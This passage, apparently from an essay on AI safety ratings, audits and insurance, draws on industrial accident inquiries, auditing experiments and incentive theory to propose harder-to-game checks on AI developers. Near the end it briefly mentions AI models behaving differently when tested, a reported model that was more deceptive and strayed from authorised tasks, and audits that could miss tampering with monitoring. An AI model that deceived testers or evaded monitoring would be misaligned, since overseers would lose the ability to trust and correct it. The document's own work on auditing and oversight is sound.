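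BP also had data on the relevant hazard. Leaks and other losses of containment at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By August 2004, the refinery had caused more than 90% of that year's process safety losses across BP's refineries. In earlier years, the same vent system had eight serious releases of flammable material, which neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated. These near misses were especially informative because the same kind of release could cause a disaster if it ignited while people were nearby.

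The same mistake affected government oversight. According to the CSB, the federal workplace safety agency concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and so paid less attention to rare disasters. If an AI insurer, a regulator and large customers all relied on the same rating, they would all miss the risks it overlooked. For example, a rating based mostly on offensive or biased answers could reassure all of them about a developer that barely protects its model weights.

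Rewarding a better measure would not have fully solved the problem. BP tracked what share of its process safety tasks staff completed, such as repairs that an audit had called for. The share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the responsible manager noted that it had fallen since BP removed the measure from its bonus formula in 2003. The bonus may have led staff to do the work, or only to mark it as done. In its 2005 plan, the refinery complained about the quality of the tasks, so even the 95% may have looked better than it was.

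The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel also examined four similar sites that had not had the accident, which accident investigators rarely do. It found serious departures from safe practice at all five of BP's US refineries, so BP could not have predicted from these faults alone which refinery would explode. The comparison of process safety losses was more informative, because Texas City stood out in it before the explosion.

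### Davis-Besse: a good rating that reduced scrutiny

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it was already bulging slightly. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

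The reactor's lid had probably been corroding for several years. Throughout that time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rated the plant's operator a "good performer", according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). INPO, the industry body, also graded the plant but kept the grades confidential.

The good rating made the corrosion harder to discover, because it led the regulator to inspect less often and ask fewer questions. If each inspection has a 20% chance of catching a slowly developing fault, ten inspections would miss it 11% of the time, and five would miss it 33% of the time. Fewer inspections also produce fewer bad findings, so the rating stays good. A regulator that checked well-rated AI developers less often could create the same feedback loop.

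Inspectors stationed at the plant knew of acid deposits on the lid and of air monitors clogged with acid. In 2000, one of them saw a picture of the rust and acid on the lid. The inspectors did not understand how serious these warning signs could be and did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood.

One of the plant's main indicators, leakage from the cooling system, could also stay favourable while the lid dissolved. Plants have to keep this leakage below a fixed limit, but the limit was chosen to catch large leaks and was nearly useless as a warning of this kind of damage. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* explains that a leak far below the limit, too small for existing systems to measure directly, could corrode steel at about 4 inches a year. At that rate, acid would get through the lid in about 20 months, less than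 the two years between the plant's refuelling shutdowns. Some of the regulator's staff knew of the tests that had produced the corrosion rate, but most did not.

Findings at similar plants provided a better forecast. By the end of November 2001, every other US plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer had found cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. The regulator had asked such plants to inspect their lids by 31 December. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the end of March, and they agreed on mid-February. GAO's consultants found that the risk estimate behind this decision was too low and so uncertain that it had little value. Even that low estimate was above the risk that the regulator normally accepts.

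The regulator's own task force agreed that the damage at Davis-Besse was preventable and that the regulator had failed to use information it already had when assessing the plant, though hindsight makes it easy to blame the inspectors too much. The regulator then rejected GAO's recommendation to develop further ways of spotting declining safety early. NEI Magazine explains that the regulator sorts inspection findings into four colours, from green to red. It rated the Davis-Besse damage red only after workers had found the hole.

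### Nimrod: a safety case that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most likely reached a very hot air pipe near the right wing.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence contractor QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, blamed all three organisations. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the fleet had flown for more than 30 years, and so treated the safety case as a document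 they had to produce.

BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. The ministry's team later dealt with the remaining hazards on a basis that Haddon-Cave considered inadequate and unrealistic.

A rater who gave one point for having a safety case and another for independent review would have given the Nimrod both. Asking what share of the hazards was still open would have exposed the problem at first, but not after the ministry's team had closed them on paper. Someone needed to check a few of the closed hazards against the aircraft itself.

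Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible, because such an analysis should look for places where fuel could meet a hot pipe. But engineers had missed this danger for decades, so a careful safety case may have missed it too.

Staff at Texas City had the same habit on a smaller scale. CSB found that they had ticked off critical steps in the startup procedure without doing them, and had marked an outdated version of the procedure as current. Someone had also ticked off the safety review for the trailers, although nobody had properly analysed the danger. Similarly, an AI developer could score much better on its safety framework by copying its competitors' best wording, without changing anything its engineers do.

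### AI safety frameworks that change after publication

An AI developer's safety framework is both a promise and the standard outsiders use to judge the developer's conduct. If the developer can rewrite the framework, it can do less and still comply fully with it.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens and whether developers tell readers about it. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks that could still be found. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. For twelve revisions, Zhu traced each commitment from the old version to the new one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who must act, what triggers the action or how firm the promise is.

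Zhu then read the developer's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and checked whether someone who read only that account would learn of each change. Developers had published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They fully announced 36% of these changes, hinted at another 34%, for instance by saying that a group of commitments had changed without saying how, and did not mention the remaining 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

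| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened or added | Not fully announced | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 32 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 30 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 12 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 21 | 48% | 11% |
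| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 70 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 71% | 25% |

Developers failed to fully announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind had defined a threshold for AI research as substantially faster progress than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. In a revision, it dropped both the example and the dates, and described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

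Zhu found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. That figure leaves out new commitments, so it does not show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. With new commitments included, the twelve revisions weakened, removed or moved 230 commitments and strengthened or added 250. Excluding Meta's revision reverses the balance, to 219 and 180. A simple count also treats the loss of a promise to stop development the same as a new promise to publish a summary, so it cannot show whether safety improved or declined.

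A weakness of the method is that Claude models did much of the coding and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether the developer had fully or only partly announced a change, but they agreed with him 94% of the time on whether the account mentioned it at all. The 30% is therefore more reliable than the 64% that developers did not fully announce.

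A redline, which is a copy of the text with every edit marked, can show all 86 changes, including small ones that would be tedious to list in a blog post. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. That revision removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention the removal.

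Developers replaced nine files at the same web address or under the same version label, and two of the replacements made material changes. Two raters could therefore score different texts and believe they had scored the same one. California has required developers to publish and justify material modifications since January 2026, but the law has not clearly improved disclosure. Developers did not fully announce 60% of the changes in three revisions before then and 67% in five revisions afterwards. With so few revisions, the increase may be due to chance.

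### Why developers weakened their pledges to pause

In an emergency, the most important part of a safety framework is the promise to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Reviewers for the institute's AI Safety Index complained of a "moving goalpost" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the board.

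Several of the companies cite their competitors when explaining their safety policies. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind has written that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if other developers adopted similar ones.

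This argument is partly reasonable, because a pause by one company does little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But the companies could have foreseen their rivals' conduct when they made their pledges, and each company that loosens its pledge gives the others a better reason to do the same.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they could support a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such proposal requires several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify, and that no company has promised to stop first. Such conditions greatly reduce the value of a pledge. If six developers each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to stop, all six would agree only 26% of the time.

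Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a good reason to be cautious about the claim that the changes undermined safety, but anyone can check what the companies changed by comparing the old and new frameworks.

Ratings may also have encouraged pledges that companies could not keep. A developer gets credit for a strong promise as soon as it publishes one. It may lose only a little of that credit when it withdraws the promise years later, and none if the rater never reads the new version.

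### A transparency rating that companies could ignore

A rating can also fail because companies don't care enough about it to respond. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman et al., *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

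Participation fell even more sharply. In 2024, the researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 submitted a report on their own practices. In 2025, they contacted 23, and only 7 did. One company said its team was too busy. The researchers searched for public information on six others that had not submitted reports, including Anthropic and Mistral, and scored them.

Part of the fall in the average comes from changes to the index. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 36 were derived from old ones, and 55 were new. Some indicators became stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point for saying its model could do "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became more lenient, such as the one that now requires companies to name only their five largest data sources of each kind instead of all of them.

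The mix of companies also changed. Four of the 13 companies in 2025 were new to the index, and they averaged about 22 points. The nine that had also taken part in 2024 averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall in the average from 58. Five other companies left after 2024, which also affected the average.

Some companies scored lower, but the new criteria make it hard to tell how much less they disclosed. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it didn't submit a report, which companies can use to disclose unpublished information. In 2024, they did so on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

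The best evidence of a real decline is that companies have stopped publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers could make a cleaner comparison by reporting each company's results on the indicators that did not change, though there are only nine.

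IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, so at least some companies can disclose this much. The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. A lower insurance premium would give them a reason to seek a high score, but also to raise it without disclosing anything useful.

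## Experiments and remedies: keeping a rating tied to real safety

The strongest evidence that better auditing can reduce actual harm comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit measuring their air and water pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for some plants and compare the results (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

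The old system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, which means many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

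The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

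At plants that stayed under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, but repeat measurements found that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system, compared with about 5% under the new one. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

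Plants in the group with the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of water pollution, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

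Pass rates would have misled a rater. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings truly within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Auditors under the new system reported 68% of readings as within the limit, compared with 83% under the old one. A rater who had only these reports would have concluded that plants under the new system polluted more, when they actually polluted less.

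Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, although something else might have changed at the same time. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks for its regular audits, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*.

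AI developers could copy much of this by paying into a common fund and letting the Standards Authority for Frontier AI assign auditors by lot, but it would probably work less well than in Gujarat. Experts who assess a developer's safety culture may disagree in good faith, whereas laboratories that measure the same pollutant should get similar answers, so it is hard to pay the experts for accuracy. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while few organisations can assess a frontier developer. Honest reports mattered to the plants because the regulator acted on them, and in the year before the study about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off. Nobody has yet said what the Standards Authority could do to a developer with a bad report.

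### Why rewarding a score can backfire

The accuracy payments rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted from auditors. But a safety rating covers only part of what an insurer wants from a developer, and rewarding that part may make the rest worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when this happens in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In one of their examples, it is easier to measure whether a builder finishes on time than whether the builder pays attention to detail.

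Suppose a developer's security team is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how it divides them. Some of its work, such as documenting procedures, counts towards the safety rating, while the rest, such as looking for weaknesses that nobody has listed, doesn't. Both are essential, so let the value of the team's work be rated hours times unrated hours. If the manager asks the team to split its time equally, the value is 20 × 20 = 400. Now the company adds a bonus for each rated hour. However small the bonus is, the team earns most by doing only rated work. Even if it now works 50 hours, the value is 50 × 0 = 0. In this case the company should pay no bonus, even though the rated work is useful and the company can measure it perfectly.

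This case is extreme because the team doesn't care which work it does. More generally, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best reward for an hour of rated work is

(*R* − *dU*) / (1 + *n*),

where *R* is the value of another hour of rated work, *U* is the value of another hour of unrated work, and *d* is the number of unrated hours that each extra rated hour displaces. The term *n* grows with the noise in the measurement and with the team's dislike of risk. If *R* is $100, *U* is $150 and *d* is 0.5, the top line is only $25. If *n* is 1, the best reward is $12.50, an eighth of what the rated work is worth. If *d* is more than two-thirds, the formula gives a negative reward, so the company should discourage the rated work.

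When the two kinds of work help each other, *d* is negative and the best reward is larger. This is a good reason to rate exercises instead of documents. Rehearsing the response to a break-in may help a team discover weaknesses, but polishing the wording of its plan probably won't.

Displacement also happens in practice. In a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories, Hong, Hossain and colleagues, in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, found that a bonus for quantity made workers sacrifice quality. In an observational study, *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that after the US government began publishing report cards on nursing homes, the homes improved on the measures in the report cards and got worse on others.

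Holmstrom (2018) wrote that strong financial incentives inside firms "can be very dysfunctional". In the 1991 model, strong incentives work better for independent contractors who own the assets they work with, because they bear the losses from their own neglect. An AI developer also bears small losses itself, but in a catastrophe it would probably go bankrupt long before compensating everyone, so it has too little reason to protect the public from the worst outcomes.

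### How strongly premiums should follow a score

An insurer should therefore adjust premiums only slightly for a safety score until someone has shown that the score predicts losses. Suppose a perfect measure of risk would justify a 20% discount for top-rated developers. If the score's correlation with freedom from catastrophe is only 0.22, as in the earlier example based on the nuclear survey, the justified discount is about 4% (0.22 × 20%). It would be smaller still if developers worked mainly on raising their scores.

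One objection is that weak rewards change nothing. On a premium of $1 million, a 4% discount is worth $40,000, which wouldn't pay for one security engineer. Studies of hospitals give the objection some support. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care* found in a randomised trial that publishing hospitals' quality scores did not significantly improve the treatment of heart attacks or heart failure. In the US, Medicare has tied some of its payments to hospitals' performance. *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* found no sign over four years that deaths fell more at hospitals with a higher risk of penalties.

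But that last result also counts against stronger rewards, since hospitals with more to lose did no better. *Combined impact of Medicare’s hospital pay for performance programs* describes the money at stake in three such schemes as substantial but reports no consistent improvement. These studies are observational and may have missed small benefits, but they give little reason to expect that a bigger discount for a doubtful score would make AI developers safer.

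An insurer could also use rules, such as refusing to cover any developer that doesn't allow surprise tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers often use rules when they can't measure performance well enough to reward it. The insurer could punish false evidence severely while rewarding good scores only a little. In Gujarat, the most accurate auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate. A strong incentive for accuracy is much safer than one for good scores, because it rewards accurate evidence whatever it shows.

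### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Unannounced checks have experimental support because they were part of the Gujarat package. The auditors' own visits were less useful, since plants knew the dates and could run their pollution controls for the day. Surprise checks should also be frequent, because the drop in hospital deaths during unannounced inspections disappeared once the inspectors had left. Ten short exercises spread over a year would probably change behaviour more than one long visit.

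In a more demanding kind of check, the tester secretly plants a harmless fault, such as an account with permissions it shouldn't have, and waits to see whether anyone reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical argument for contracts of this kind and describe the repeat readings in their experiment as a good substitute. Their results therefore support a similar method, but they didn't test planted faults. Because the tester knows how many faults were planted, a developer can't look good by failing to notice them.

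Having outsiders re-run evaluations has the most direct support, because the engineering colleges did the same with the pollution readings. Suppose a developer exaggerates ten of its test results and outsiders re-run a random fifth of all the results it submits. The chance that they miss all ten is about 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The outsiders should choose the sample only after the developer has submitted its results. Nursing homes again show the risk of trusting a company's own figures. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* explains that researchers have found substantial underreporting in the data that homes submit about their residents.

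The argument for rotating or undisclosed criteria follows from the multitask model. A rater could publish 50 criteria and score every developer on the same ten, drawn at random after the deadline for evidence. Developers would have a reason to work on all 50. However, a developer that meets 35 of the 50 could easily score anywhere from 5 to 9 out of 10 by luck. Changing the criteria also makes scores hard to compare across years, as happened with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A sensible compromise is to keep a fixed core of criteria for comparison and draw the rest at random. For tests of models, the questions should stay secret, and developers should agree not to train on them.

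Expiry dates for scores suit an industry whose products change every few months. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation whose activities change may have to get its approval amended. This shows that regulators can run such a system, but not how much safety it adds. Renewal could become routine paperwork, so a fixed date should be a maximum, and a major change, such as moving model weights to a new data centre, should make the score expire sooner.

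A written judgement alongside the score lets assessors record concerns that no criterion covers. An inspector at Davis-Besse who saw rust on the reactor's lid could have described it there, although that would have helped only if someone had understood what it meant. But judgements are easier to influence than measurements, so two assessors should write their opinions separately before comparing them, and the rater should publish how often they disagree. Until there is evidence that these opinions predict anything, they should lead to further checks and not directly to higher premiums.

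The evidence for giving credit for disclosure is weak. In *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes*, US hospitals that chose to publish their results for stroke patients gave 95.2% of patients every recommended treatment, compared with 92.3% at other hospitals. But good hospitals have more reason to publish, so the difference doesn't show that publishing made them better. Disclosure should be scored separately from safety, so that neither can make up for the other. Because of reporting bias, a rater should give credit for telling affected people about incidents promptly, and never for having few incidents to report.

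Finally, raters should stop awarding points for items that every developer passes, since these can't separate one developer from another. They should instead make these items entry requirements, check them at random, and refuse to rate any developer that fails one. Dropping the items entirely would be riskier, because developers might neglect a practice that no longer earns points, as nursing homes got worse on qualities that the report cards left out.

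### AI Assurance Levels and an "auditor of auditors"

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for AI, includes several of these remedies. It describes four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
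|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through its normal interface; company statements; some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; internal records; interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
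| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus checks on computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible in January 2026. At level 1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. Audits become much more useful to a rater at level 2, because auditors then repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and check whether staff follow its policies.

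The levels distinguish what a developer promises from what it does, which SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks don't do. But a high level doesn't mean that a developer is safe, since a level 3 audit could establish with little doubt that it is dangerous. A high level doesn't help with predictive validity either, because an auditor can be certain that a developer follows a procedure without knowing whether the procedure prevents catastrophes.

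No developer would pay $300,000 for the cheapest audit to save $40,000 on insurance premiums. Demand for audits would have to come from regulators, large customers or insurers who refuse cover without an audit.

Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would set standards with government approval, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the power to repeat audits is especially important. The state could already ban dishonest auditors before the experiment, but the threat had little effect while nobody was repeating their measurements.

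Payment is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues want fees that don't depend on the result, but they recognise that an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. They call for urgent research on alternatives and would require independent payment at level 3. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models and so stand to gain from more auditing, but this makes their doubts about client-paid audits more credible.

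### Checks against empty compliance

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for research presented as making AI safer, and seven mechanisms to stop people from following them in name only. Two of the mechanisms are random spot checks of published material and a lottery that selects important claims for independent testing. Because the lottery chooses the claims, researchers can't offer only their best work for testing.

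The other mechanisms mostly concern records. Researchers would publish digital fingerprints of their files, keep a public list of corrections, log what they withhold and why, include certain minimum details in reports on attempts to break a system, and state any special access they had. Raters could start using fingerprints right away to detect when a developer replaces its safety framework at the same web address without telling anyone, which Zhu found had happened several times.

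Independent checking seems to be rare in this research. In a pilot sample of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent test of its main claim, although with so few papers the true share could be as high as 28%. There is also little evidence that the proposed mechanisms work. Two people who applied the scoring system to the same three papers agreed on 83% of their marks, which shows that it is usable but not that it improves research. Navaie describes the scheme as a proposal that has not yet been validated.

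Both proposals also have to deal with the possibility that AI models behave differently when someone is testing them.

### Outside assessors with inside access

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

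OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Embedding an assessor in a company is a big improvement on reading its published policies, because the assessor could compare a rule with what staff do. Some redactions are reasonable, since a report that explained how to steal a model's weights would make everyone less safe. But readers need to know how much is missing, so each assessor could publish the number of redactions, the general reason for each and the length of any delay. The delay matters because a finding that arrives six months late may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

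Inside access gives assessors better evidence, but it doesn't make them independent as the Gujarat auditors were. The companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, and an assessor that wants to stay may hesitate to write a harsh report. People who work closely with a company may also come to share the views of its staff. Assigning assessors by lot would reduce the first problem. Replacing them every few years would reduce the second, but it would also remove people who have learned how the company works.

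METR now has a role at both companies, which could help raters if it asks the same questions at each. But anything METR tends to overlook may also go unnoticed at two of the leading developers.

### Scoring decisions instead of documents

Embedded assessors could also help raters score what a developer decides when safety conflicts with its plans. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

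This decision is better evidence about OpenAI than a promise in its safety framework, because delaying a model costs more than writing a promise. It also shows that the tests could affect a release. But it is only one decision, made while OpenAI's agents were getting a lot of bad publicity, and outsiders don't know how often a model has failed a test and gone on sale anyway.

A rater shouldn't simply count cancelled releases. Suppose Developers A and B each test 20 models. Ten of A's models fail and it holds back 3 of them, while only 2 of B's fail and it holds back both. A has cancelled more releases, but it held back only 30% of its failed models, while B held back all of its own. B also produced fewer models that failed.

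The share of failures that a developer acts on is a better measure, but developers could raise it by making the tests easier. They should therefore record the pass marks before testing and give them to an outside assessor. For each release, the assessor would compare the pass marks with the results and with what the developer did next. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The most useful check for a rater is whether it passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, with the same pass marks.

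Some of the most important decisions never reach a formal review. An engineer may postpone a security repair, or a manager may decide that a warning isn't worth investigating. Assessors could draw a random sample of safety concerns that staff raised during the year and find out what happened to each. This would be slow, but the results would be much harder to fake than a policy on raising concerns.

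### Rewriting one indicator

Developers can currently satisfy the indicator "has an incident-response plan" by producing a document. The version below tests whether they can stop the thief with the stolen password. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Timed exercise | On ten dates a year that the security team doesn't know, outside testers log in with a real staff password and try to copy a dummy file as large as the model's weights. |
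| Pass mark | In at least eight of the ten exercises, staff cut off access within two hours and before the testers finish copying. In a separate drill, they reach the right person at an affected organisation within 72 hours. |
| Independent evidence | Scores come from the testers' own records and the network's automatic logs. A second team checks two exercises chosen at random. |
| Expiry date | The result lasts 12 months, or until the developer moves its weights or replaces its monitoring system. After that, the rating lists the developer as untested. |
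| Revision after a real incident | Within 60 days of a serious intrusion at any developer, the rater compares it with the exercise. If the exercise would have missed the weakness, the rater changes it for every developer. |

The two-hour limit is the time the thief needed to copy the weights in the earlier example. If faster networks cut the copying time to 30 minutes, the limit should fall as well.

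Ten exercises are enough to separate good developers from bad ones most of the time. A developer that stops 90% of such attacks has a 93% chance of passing, while one that stops half has a 5% chance. If there were only one exercise, the weaker developer would pass half the time. Developers in between are harder to judge, since one that stops 70% of attacks still has a 38% chance of passing. The rater should therefore publish the number of successes and the time for each exercise, not just whether the developer passed.

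The 72-hour drill tests for the kind of slow notification that followed the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. A written plan could easily have looked adequate, but a drill would have shown whether OpenAI's staff knew whom to contact.

Under the revision rule, a developer shouldn't lose points for promptly reporting a real intrusion. It may get a harder exercise next time, but so will its competitors. A developer that hides an intrusion should lose its entire score for this indicator, because otherwise hiding it would be the easiest way to avoid a harder test.

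Developers could still game the new indicator. A security team might learn to recognise the testers' habits, so the testers should change their methods and sometimes imitate recent real attacks. The team might also neglect keeping intruders out, because only catching them earns points. A second exercise could measure how often testers get in when they start without a password.
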